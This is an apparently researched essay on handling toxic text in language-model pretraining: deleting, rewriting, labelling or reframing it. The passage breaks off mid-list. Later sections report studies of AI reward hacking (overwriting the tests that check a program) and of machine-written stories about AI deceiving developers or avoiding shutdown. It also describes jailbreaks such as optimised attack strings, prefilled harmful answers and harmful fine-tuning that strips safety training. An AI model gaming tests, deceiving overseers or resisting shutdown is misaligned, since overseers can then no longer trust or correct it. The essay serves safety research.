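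Another possible explanation is that 4chan posts share a recognisable style. A model that infers what kind of author is writing might come to associate most abuse with that one kind of author, and steering away from it could then remove most of the abuse. The few abusive passages in the clean model's training data come from many kinds of writer, so no single direction would capture them. If this explanation is right, steering benefits from the abuse being concentrated in one voice, and it matters little whether the model understands the abuse. The experiment used only 4chan to represent toxic text, but a version with toxic text from many places could test this.

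A model may also not need much toxic text to recognise toxicity. In the tests by Schick and colleagues, the best model by far was the largest T5, which was trained on C4 after a word-list filter had been applied. It had 11 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2, and it could use context from both directions, so its size or design could explain the result. Still, larger models may learn to recognise abuse from the small amount that any filter misses and from news reports and other discussions of it. The models in Li and colleagues' study were small and briefly trained, and they scored about 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. An effect in such models could easily shrink in larger ones.

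DPO also had surprisingly little effect on the clean model, whose ToxiGen score fell only from 41.4 to 38.9. The preference data covered general helpfulness, not toxicity. Lee and colleagues used preference pairs that targeted toxicity, and DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity. GPT-2's training data also contained a fair amount of toxic text, so a clean model may not respond as well. Still, better preference data might give the clean model much of the benefit that the other model got from the 4chan posts.

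Schick and colleagues had people judge some of their GPT-2 continuations, which were also scored by Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. With steering, the share rated toxic fell from 39.0% to 19.7% according to the human raters and from 69.0% to 31.0% according to Perspective. Perspective rated many more continuations toxic than people did, but the relative improvement was similar. This gives some reason to trust its comparisons between models even when its absolute scores are wrong. However, steering might only make the prejudice more polite, and Perspective tends to miss politely worded prejudice.

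Li and colleagues overstate their result when they claim a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. Even if the effect holds in large models, it depends on the later treatment staying in place. Anyone with a copy of an open model can switch off the steering, and without it the model would be more toxic than one trained on clean text (46.1 against 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts). The experiment with seven neurons suggests that DPO can be fragile too. The case for toxic pretraining data is therefore stronger for a company that keeps its model on its own servers than for one that publishes the weights.

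### Later results

Later evidence is mixed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that including harmful data in pretraining sometimes makes a model safer and sometimes makes it less safe.

Some of the apparently contrary results concern a later stage of training. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to otherwise benign data raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 41% on one set of prompts and from 62% to 86% on another. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 had already finished pretraining, so the unsafe examples must have been added later, when a model learns to behave as an assistant. The figures also resemble the undisputed results for the 4chan models before detoxification.

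Research on image generators supports deletion more strongly. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe images, and that filtering them out of the training data did not systematically reduce quality. The benefit was not permanent, since further training on exclusively safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition. The comparison with language models is also limited because image generators don't have to hold conversations about racism.

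The most informative result may come from outside research on toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared deleting whole documents with filtering out only the relevant tokens as ways to remove a field of knowledge from pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data could still tell when a text belonged to the missing field. Compared with using unfiltered data, token-level filtering made it easier to then train models to refuse questions about the field, while document-level filtering made it harder. The document-level result fits the argument for keeping harmful text, but the token-level result suggests that a model can learn when to refuse questions about a subject without being good at it, provided the model has seen enough of the surrounding text to recognise the subject.

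That would also favour masking and reframing, which both preserve the context around harmful text. Maini and colleagues likewise suspected that models need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, after a model trained only on safe text did worse than they expected. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that deleting scientific knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons, nonetheless seems to give lasting protection, and suggests that toxicity may work differently.

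### Raw and reframed exposure

None of this shows that reframed text would have the same effect as raw 4chan posts. If the benefit comes from recognising toxicity, reframed text should also provide it, perhaps more efficiently, because it can explain why a remark is racist, which a model would otherwise have to infer from thousands of insults. But if the benefit comes from having a distinct toxic voice that post-training can suppress, reframing could reduce the benefit by removing that voice.

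Li and colleagues provide a little evidence on a treatment halfway between the two. For comparison, they tested an earlier method that adds a sentence before each training text stating whether it is toxic, leaves the text itself unchanged, and then uses the non-toxic label in the prompt. Toxicity was 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the untreated clean model, and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2. The label therefore helped a great deal with statements about minorities but hardly at all with half-finished sentences from angry web pages. CTRL's Wikipedia label similarly made little difference when such a prompt followed it.

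The materials for a direct comparison exist. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) took 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan collection that Li and colleagues used, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite them to remove the abuse while keeping any useful knowledge of the world. Researchers could pretrain one model on the raw posts and another on rewritten ones, then give both the same preference training. If the second model produced no more toxic language than the first, the insults themselves would have been unnecessary. A third model, trained on posts rewritten to explain what was wrong with them, would show whether the explanation helps.

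## Does reframing harmful text reduce harmful output?

*Safety Pretraining* comes fairly close to such a comparison. Maini and colleagues pretrained small models on web text filtered, rewritten or labelled in different ways, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests. Rewriting lowered the rate, but it accounts for a modest part of the paper's headline improvement, and they handled the worst documents differently.

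### From safety score to training text

The researchers scored each page in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe). They used the score to decide how to handle the page.

| Score | Typical content, according to the scoring instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | Keep unchanged |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol | Rewrite |
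| 2 | Minor insults, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | Rewrite |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crime | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for harmful acts, private information | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

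Each page gets the score of its most unsafe part. Two classifiers scored every page, and the researchers kept the higher score, which catches more unsafe pages but produces more false alarms. In an early trial, Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, gave a score of 4 to an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade, citing "potential radiation exposure". The researchers chose another model for scoring but kept Llama 3.1 8B for rewriting.

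The scale combines a page's subject and its attitude in one score. A brief, indirect mention of someone's religious beliefs is enough for a 2, so an article that mentions Methodism in passing would go to the rewriter if the classifiers followed the instructions literally. Much of the text scored between 1 and 3 is therefore not harmful in any ordinary sense.

For each of these pages, the software picked one of twelve styles at random, including a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script and a conversation between a parent and child. Llama's instructions are to write for middle-school children, keep the core ideas and explain why anything sensitive is sensitive. An earlier prompt for a high-level overview produced text that left out too much. Prompting for a script that a teacher could read aloud preserved more. The finished collection, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

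The instructions also require every sentence to be safe when read alone. This matters because a warning after a hateful quotation doesn't change how the model learns the quotation. If the rewriter obeys the rule, the model has no hateful sentence to learn. Phrases from a list of harmful expressions became much rarer in the rewritten text. They didn't disappear, which is expected because the text still discusses crime and abuse.

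Llama treated pages scored 4 or 5 very differently, turning each one into a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful related to the page and the other politely declines, explains why and perhaps suggests an alternative. It then turned the dialogue into an article about the ethical principle involved. A page of instructions for hacking a bank would become a request for help with hacking and a refusal, then an article about respecting other people's property. For the worst documents, the method amounts to deleting the original and writing a new text on the same topic.

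### The lynching postcard

The paper's main example of rewriting is a web page that shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is leftover website text, such as an invitation to comment.

In the rewritten version, a child who has seen the picture asks a parent about it. The parent calls lynching a very painful part of the country's history and connects it to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The original page gave no explanation, but a model could learn from the new one that lynching was wrong and some of the reasons people did it.

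The printed excerpt of the conversation is also much vaguer than the caption. It doesn't mention Duluth, 1920 or the number of victims, and it describes murder as "very hurtful things". It also omits the souvenirs, which show better than anything else on the page how openly people approved of lynching. The child mentions trees, which the caption doesn't. Later lines may restore some of these facts, but the excerpt is a poor source for anyone who wants to know what happened.

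The original was not hateful either. Its caption is neutral, and the page would probably count as topical under Mendu and colleagues' policy for web pages. The example therefore shows what rewriting does to text about a painful subject, but not what it does to hateful text.

### What each step added

All the models in the main experiment had 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they went through nearly identical post-training, which included examples of refusals, and then benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The researchers gave them harmful requests from standard test sets, and another model judged the answers. Answers that were vague or merely discussed the harmful act didn't count as harmful.

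| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| The same, plus rewritten pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| The same, plus warning tags and a decoding method that uses them | about 8.4% | −11.6 |

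Maini and colleagues give the same first and last figures in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The preprint's introduction has 8.3% instead of 8.4%, a negligible difference.

A developer who now trains on raw text would care most about the fall from 38.8% to 33.6%, about a sixth of the total improvement. Rewriting looks better when compared with deleting every page scored above 0, since it then accounts for 29% of the fall from 43.8% to 8.4%. The moral lessons added the least of the four measures by the paper's own figures, although the paper credits them with the largest gain.

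The refusals are examples of the behaviour that scores well on the test, so it is unsurprising that they helped. The rewritten pages contain few or no such examples, so any benefit from them has to come from how the model generalises. This makes their 10-point effect more interesting than the refusals' effect, though the two are similar in size.

Two missing comparisons make it hard to say how much of that effect comes from reframing. One would add the refusals and moral lessons to raw web text, to show whether rewriting still helps when they are present. The other would rewrite harmless pages as lessons and podcasts. Clear, machine-written teaching material often helps small models learn, so the benefit might come partly from training on 100 billion tokens of it, whatever the subject. The researchers also added the measures in only one order, so we can't tell what each would contribute by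 itself.

The most surprising result, for pages scored 0, led Maini and colleagues to suspect that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. *Deep Ignorance* groups this result with the 4chan experiments as cases where filtering harmful text left models less robust to certain attacks. But the difference from raw text is only five points, in one size of model, so it is weak evidence against deletion in general.

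### What the figures measure

The test only counts answers to harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often a model insults someone who asks for something harmless, such as help with a recipe. A change of voice seems most likely to prevent this kind of failure. A model could become more willing to refuse harmful requests and still be just as rude as before.

The researchers also had the base models continue the beginnings of harmful texts, which comes closer to measuring what a model tends to write. These prompts were deliberately adversarial. The model trained on raw text produced a harmful continuation 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with the full set of safety measures. Neither model had received post-training, so that can't explain the difference. But the second model was trained on refusals and moral lessons as well as rewritten pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate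 the effect of rewriting.

According to the paper, every model had an attack success rate near zero after post-training, and mathematics training then nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate. These statements can't both be exact, because a rate that nearly quadruples to 38.8% must have started at around 10%. Either way, the models looked similar until the mathematics training weakened what they had learned in post-training, and the pretraining data made a large difference only after that.

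General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw text, 42.7% with only the pages scored 0, and 43.5% with the rewritten pages added. But the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 34.6% to 33.0% when the researchers added the rewritten pages. If rewriting restored many facts that deletion had removed, that score should have risen. The drop is small, but it is consistent with the vagueness of the postcard conversation.

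### When to introduce the rewritten text

Sam and colleagues, all of whom also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested when in pretraining to introduce the rewritten pages, refusals and tags. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One received this safety data from the start. Two trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before receiving it, and the fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

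The best starting point depended on how the models generated text. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam is a search that uses the warning tags to avoid harmful continuations. The table lists which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate, and the researchers present the rates themselves in charts.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
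|---|---|---|
| Base model continues a harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised attack string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. This is consistent with the author-inference account, in which rewritten pages give the model sober discussions to imitate that deletion does not provide. But the refusals could also explain the result. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on raw text, so it can't confirm that deletion is worse than doing nothing.

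More rewritten text does not always make a model safer. A model that began receiving the safety data 20% of the way through pretraining saw about a fifth less of it than one that received it from the start, but was often safer under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but they didn't test this explanation.

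Their linear probes separated safe from unsafe text in the model's final layer more cleanly the earlier the safety data began, especially when the data included tags. The model that had the data from the start, and so the clearest internal distinction, was usually the safest with SafeBeam, but it wasn't with ordinary sampling. A model may therefore represent the distinction clearly without using it when generating text.

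The last row of the table shows a limit of these measures. When an attacker searched for a string of text that makes the model comply, and the model used ordinary sampling, neither the timing of the safety data nor its absence made a noticeable difference.

Under ordinary sampling, models given the data early didn't refuse more harmless requests, and they complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers was helpful. On a separate set of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining didn't worsen results overall, though they acknowledge in their introduction that excessive refusal modestly reduced helpfulness.

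This experiment also gives a better sign that the new text preserves knowledge. The model with safety data from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe pages. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which similar models all scored between 33% and 36% and the rewritten pages brought no gain. The two papers may have run the test differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, there is mixed support for the claim that rewriting preserves facts that deletion would lose.

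### Labelling harmful text without rewriting it

The largest single fall in the main experiment came from the tags and SafeBeam, which involve no rewriting. The idea is older than *Safety Pretraining*. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues conditioned pretraining on scores that reflect what people prefer. In general, such a model learns

P(text | label)

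instead of P(text). When someone uses it, the software supplies the label for good text. As Maini and colleagues describe the results, models with around 100 million parameters became less toxic this way than models that received their correction through fine-tuning.

Labelling has a clear advantage over rewriting because it leaves every fact in place, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model rewriting the text could reduce a murder to "a hurtful thing". But labelling also leaves the abusive voice in place, and anyone who controls the label can ask for that voice, which includes every user of an open model. Labels also seem to help less when the prompt itself is hostile, as the 4chan experiments suggested.

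Maini and colleagues insert their warning tag at random in about 5% of the positions in unsafe text and never in safe text, so the model learns to predict the tag wherever the surrounding text looks unsafe. SafeBeam uses that prediction to choose among several possible continuations as it generates them. After each new token, it checks how probable the tag would be next in each continuation, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and keeps the most natural of the rest.

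Suppose a fraudster asks for a message that pretends to be from a daughter with a broken phone, and SafeBeam has four partial answers. Two begin the scam, and the tag's probability is 30% for one and 20% for the other. The other two begin to decline, with tag probabilities of 2% and 1%. SafeBeam drops the two scams, even if they were the more probable answers. Because it only compares the answers with each other, it would still keep two if all four were scams and drop two if all four were harmless.

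A model that saw tags only during post-training did much worse. After the mathematics training, its attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining. Both models learned to use a similar tag, so this is some of the paper's best evidence that the stage of training matters.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, object that a randomly placed tag may come before the unsafe words it marks. They instead insert a verdict after roughly every hundred words, stating whether the passage was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. The training text ends after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop. The method uses a small safety classifier to produce the verdicts and does not rewrite the text.

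Li, Tang and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model trained to give such verdicts only in post-training. It also resisted several attacks much better than models without verdicts. Most of that protection depended on two safeguards that only the model's provider could impose. When the researchers removed them, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

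Another option is to keep the harmful beginning of a document and rewrite only what follows. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes pretraining in which an existing assistant steers the new model from an unsafe opening to a safe continuation. This addresses a weakness of rewriting whole pages, which removes the abusive openings and so gives the model little practice at continuing safely from one. A hostile prompt can still lead such a model to produce abusive text.

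### Tests by other researchers

Maini and colleagues released their finished model, SafeLM, which Li, Tang and colleagues call the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Outsiders can test it with attacks, but to find out what rewriting contributed, they would have to repeat the pretraining with and without rewriting, which is expensive even for a model this size.

Li, Tang and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own model and an ordinary model of the same size. All three refused direct harmful requests almost every time. SafeLM and the ordinary model were both vulnerable when the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer or used an optimised attack string. After fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, both had attack success rates above 75%, and SafeLM's stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam.

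These results come from the developers of a competing method, and the models differed in their post-training and in how much text they were trained on. The results don't contradict the original experiment, which fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. But they suggest that this kind of safety pretraining mainly protects against accidental damage. Somebody who deliberately trains the model to comply can undo it.

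An experiment on hate speech comes closer to measuring spontaneous toxicity. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite a collection of hateful statements so that they kept their meaning and lost their abusive wording. They then fine-tuned older models on the result, gave them statements about minorities as prompts, and generated 25 continuations of each. For the largest GPT-2, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic started at 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that is the score of two rival methods.)

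Training on text from a rewriter told only to remove the toxicity lowered the chance to 48%. For a second version, the researchers also compared the rewriter's probabilities for each next word with those of a small model trained on hate speech, and reduced the probability of words that the hate-speech model favoured. Training on this version lowered the chance to 26%. The two rewritten collections were about equally close in meaning to the originals, and the resulting models wrote with similar fluency and variety. The quality of the rewriting therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a simple instruction to a small model may not be enough.

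When the researchers also chose the best of three candidate rewrites, based on low toxicity and closeness to the original, the figure rose slightly to 28%. The full method, which also generates the candidates at several levels of randomness, lowered it to 18%, and three models with about 7 billion parameters improved by even more. However, the full method made GPT-2's continuations much more repetitive, and a model that repeats a few bland phrases will naturally produce offensive text less often. The same automatic classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the final models, which favours the method.

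Shao and colleagues fine-tuned existing base models rather than pretraining new ones, and they did not include a comparison with ordinary harmless text. That comparison matters because Gehman and colleagues found that further training on non-toxic web pages roughly halved GPT-2's toxicity on innocuous prompts. The rewriter used by Shao and colleagues also removed abuse without adding an explanation, so it may have left politely worded prejudice that the classifier missed.

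In a different experiment, Li, Tang and colleagues found that rewriting did worse than deletion. They trained 135-million-parameter models on statements about invented drugs and their effects. A statement that went from drug to effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. A statement that went from a dangerous effect to the drug counted as harmful, because someone who wanted to cause heart failure could use it to choose a drug.

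The researchers either deleted the harmful statements or rewrote them to describe the outcome as dangerous. When they forced the first word of an answer, the model trained without the statements gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the model trained on the rewritten ones. After benign fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2% and 62.0%. A warning that drug B dangerously causes heart failure still names the drug, so a reader or a model can learn the answer from it.

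The experiment counts only information as harmful, so it is a hard test for rewriting and doesn't measure effects on abuse or threats. Deletion didn't solve the problem either, because the model could often infer the harmful direction from the harmless one. Only deleting every statement about a dangerous effect brought the rates close to zero, but this also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

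## Can a description of bad behaviour teach the behaviour?

A warning that a drug causes heart failure can teach a model which drug to choose, and a description of bad behaviour might similarly teach the behaviour. Models can act on things they have only read about, and several groups of researchers have deliberately made them do so. A developer who reframes a scam message assumes that this won't happen, and that the model will learn what scammers do without becoming more inclined to do it.

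### From reading to acting

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses a fact from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English. A model that replied in German was therefore acting on a description it had seen in training.

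When the researchers trained the model on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, it performed the right task at most 6% of the time. The rate before training was 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, the model succeeded 17% of the time. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models learned to recite what a chatbot does, but they were worse at acting on the description.

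Reframing tends to produce this kind of variety. The rewriter in *Safety Pretraining* turned material on sensitive topics into lessons, podcasts and family conversations, so the training data would describe the same behaviour in many wordings.

GPT-3 could already write German, though, so the descriptions only changed when it did so. Abuse is similar, because web training data contains plenty of it. A description of how extremists talk therefore only needs to get a model trained on the web to use an ability it already has.

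The effect can be strong with a newer model and many more documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents for each of several false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models generally used the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. This method, known as synthetic document fine-tuning, worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world.

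Descriptions can also make a behaviour easier for a model to discover in later training. Berglund and colleagues trained a smaller model to write film reviews using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more, but the prompt didn't mention German. After 500 steps, a model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to earn the bonus.

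### Documents about an AI that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked for the same effect with misconduct rather than a harmless behaviour like answering in German. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose, for example by overwriting the test that checks a program.

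The researchers had a model write two sets of documents. In one set, Claude is described as reward hacking whenever it can, and in the other as never doing so. Both sets discuss reward hacking in similar vocabulary without demonstrating it. In the largest model, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a base version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second.

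Description without demonstration nearly doubled a bad behaviour, which is a risk for developers who reframe text. But the models also read tens of millions of words about an AI that refuses to cheat, and most of them then cheated less. The documents' claims about Claude seem to have mattered more than exposure to the subject, which did not cause the harm by itself.

Two of the smaller models didn't follow the pattern. In one, the cheating documents didn't increase reward hacking, and in the other, which struggled to stay on task at all, the reassuring documents didn't reduce it. The reassuring documents also had a side effect in the largest model. The share of answers that reasoned about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, probably because some of the documents argued that obeying the user is the best way to earn reward. A rewriter could make the same mistake by explaining a temptation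 in order to dismiss it.

Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero. Deception did too, except for a small increase after one form of reinforcement learning. Slight increases in reward hacking remained after every method, though some were too small to be sure of. The reassuring documents still reduced reward hacking after reinforcement learning but had no effect after supervised training on example conversations.

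Hu and colleagues call this work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They also put all the documents at the end of pretraining, which made the documents unusually prominent. Some of their tests for reward hacking used vague criteria, such as whether a text used pretentious language, so an honest answer could count as cheating.

### Putting the descriptions into pretraining

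In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of machine-written stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, spread through pretraining. In one model's documents the AI takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's it takes an aligned one. The third model's training text had almost nothing about AI, and the fourth's was ordinary web text.

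The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. The added documents covered about two thirds of the scenarios.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
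| Ordinary web text, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't extend to new scenarios. Each covered scenario had nearly 2,800 of these documents, so the model may have learned little more than the answers to the questions about those scenarios. The model trained on almost no text about AI is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the whole difference to frightening stories.

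The last two rows are the most useful comparison for reframing. The documents about aligned AI often describe a system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they are much like reframed text. They worked much better than removing the subject, including on scenarios they didn't cover.

All four models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on misaligned documents also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues compare this result with the 4chan experiments, in which toxic pretraining text made a model easier to detoxify. But when they added the misaligned documents only near the end of training, the harm could persist after post-training.

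Choosing between two written options is very different from deceiving someone. The researchers could also train each model only once. The aligned documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### Descriptions compared with demonstrations

Reframing would achieve very little if descriptions taught behaviour as well as examples do. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with examples in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model can either hire the cheapest crew or follow a charter of seven rules. They trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated five of the rules and never tested the other two.

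The documents raised compliance with the two untested rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. But many of the documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two rules with an equal amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models.

Descriptions also had much less effect than examples when the two conflicted. The researchers took a model trained on text about the charter and fine-tuned it on 8,192 cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning cases to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model's replies still recited the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit.

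On this evidence, a thousand calm accounts of racist abuse should influence a model's conduct less than a thousand abusive posts. Unfortunately, accounts that condemn the abuse also have less influence than examples of it. A model might explain fluently why slurs are wrong and still use them after a little training on text that uses them. However, the conflicting examples in this evidence came in the last stage of training, where they probably have more influence than stray hateful pages in pretraining would.

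Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model said and what it later did. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in software. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when another model argued against it. They hoped this view would stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it later learned to cheat. Instead, it learned to cheat sooner and became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during the later training prevented the wider misalignment.

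Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views influenced the views of models that later learned to cheat. If Jose and Stastny are right, reframing should work better if it starts at the beginning of pretraining, before a model has learned what usually accompanies a slur. Nobody has tested this with slurs.

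### Whether models learn to heed a warning

A warning in a training document helps only if it changes what the model learns from the rest of the document. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tests whether models can learn to discount text from an unreliable source.

The researchers defined random aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and marked each definition with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, the model saw these definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions with the same tags. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the tag that was reliable in the first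 stage.

The model had therefore learned to take more from one source than from another, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect was small but consistent, and it grew with model size. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true definitions with the other tag.

The model still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions, perhaps because the alias and the name appeared side by side. The tag affected learning because it had predicted the answers in the first stage. Another test skipped that stage and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model was more likely to give the name behind an alias after an "is" definition. But "is" definitions had no advantage on other questions, such as where the person had lived. At least in this small model, a plain denial did little to stop the denied claim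 from affecting other answers.

The effect was weaker or absent when the tag came after the name, which is another reason for a rewriter to put warnings before quotations.

Berglund and colleagues reported a related result with invented news outlets. When one outlet was right about 75% of the chatbots and its rival was right about the other 25%, GPT-3 repeated the more reliable outlet's description of a new chatbot 92% of the time. This test only required GPT-3 to recall the description. When they tested whether it would act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

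Real warnings have an advantage over random tags, because when one web page calls a claim a myth, many others usually do too. A large model has probably learned to discount such claims, which is encouraging for reframed disinformation. But a warning that an insult is cruel works differently, because the insult isn't a claim to discount, and the description of who says it and why is true. The warning has to change the voice the model writes in, which the tag experiments don't measure.

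### Text about others and text about the model

In the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues, the documents described AI systems, and the researchers then tested an AI system. Berglund and colleagues explain why this matters with an example in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

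A chatbot's prompt usually identifies it as an AI assistant, so the model doesn't have to infer this. On the author-inference account, text about AI assistants affects how the model expects an assistant to write, and the model nearly always writes as an assistant in a chat. Text about human scammers affects how it expects a scammer to write, which makes little difference unless the prompt calls for a scammer.

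Suppose that in an ordinary chat the model gives the scammer's voice a weight of 0.1%, and that this voice produces a fraudulent answer 40% of the time. The scammer's voice then adds 0.04 percentage points to the rate of fraud. If reading about scammers doubled the 40% to 80%, the voice would add 0.08 points. But if reading about dishonest AI doubled the assistant's own rate from 1% to 2%, the total would rise by about one point. These figures are invented, but they show why descriptions of other people should have little effect on what a model does by default. When a fraudster asks the model to write as a scammer, however, the scammer's voice has nearly all the weight, so those descriptions could have a large effect.

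There is some evidence that models can learn about harmful material without learning to reproduce it. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and abusers, few of the models' answers were coherently misaligned. This separation can also fail. After being rewarded for answering in German, a model that had learned about the chatbot Pangolin tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

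The subject of a text doesn't determine which of the two kinds it is. A news story about a chatbot that insulted its users is about hate speech, but it also describes what AI systems do. A rewriter who adds that chatbots readily produce messages like this one may be giving the model a bad example of its own behaviour. The results with reassuring documents suggest that mentioning an assistant that declines, or leaving AI out, would be safer.

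### What carries over to hate speech

The finding that transfers best is that a text's subject alone does little harm. Models can train extensively on text about a bad behaviour and become less likely to engage in it, if the text ties the right conduct to the right character. The size of the effects probably doesn't transfer. Both the rise to 9.1% and the fall from 45% to 9% come from documents about AI, whereas a reframed racist post is usually about people and should have a weaker effect on an assistant's default behaviour in either direction. Reframing ordinary hate speech is therefore equally unlikely to make an assistant hateful or much kinder.

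Out-of-context reasoning is more of a concern for capability. A model that has read many accounts of how a movement disguises its slogans may be able to write disguised slogans when asked, even if it has never seen one.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by using a prejudice that doesn't exist. Researchers could invent an island where people on the south shore call those on the north shore "saltbacks" and accuse them of fouling the wells. They would then pretrain five models on the same web text, with different additions:

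- nothing about the island
- posts by southerners who use the insult
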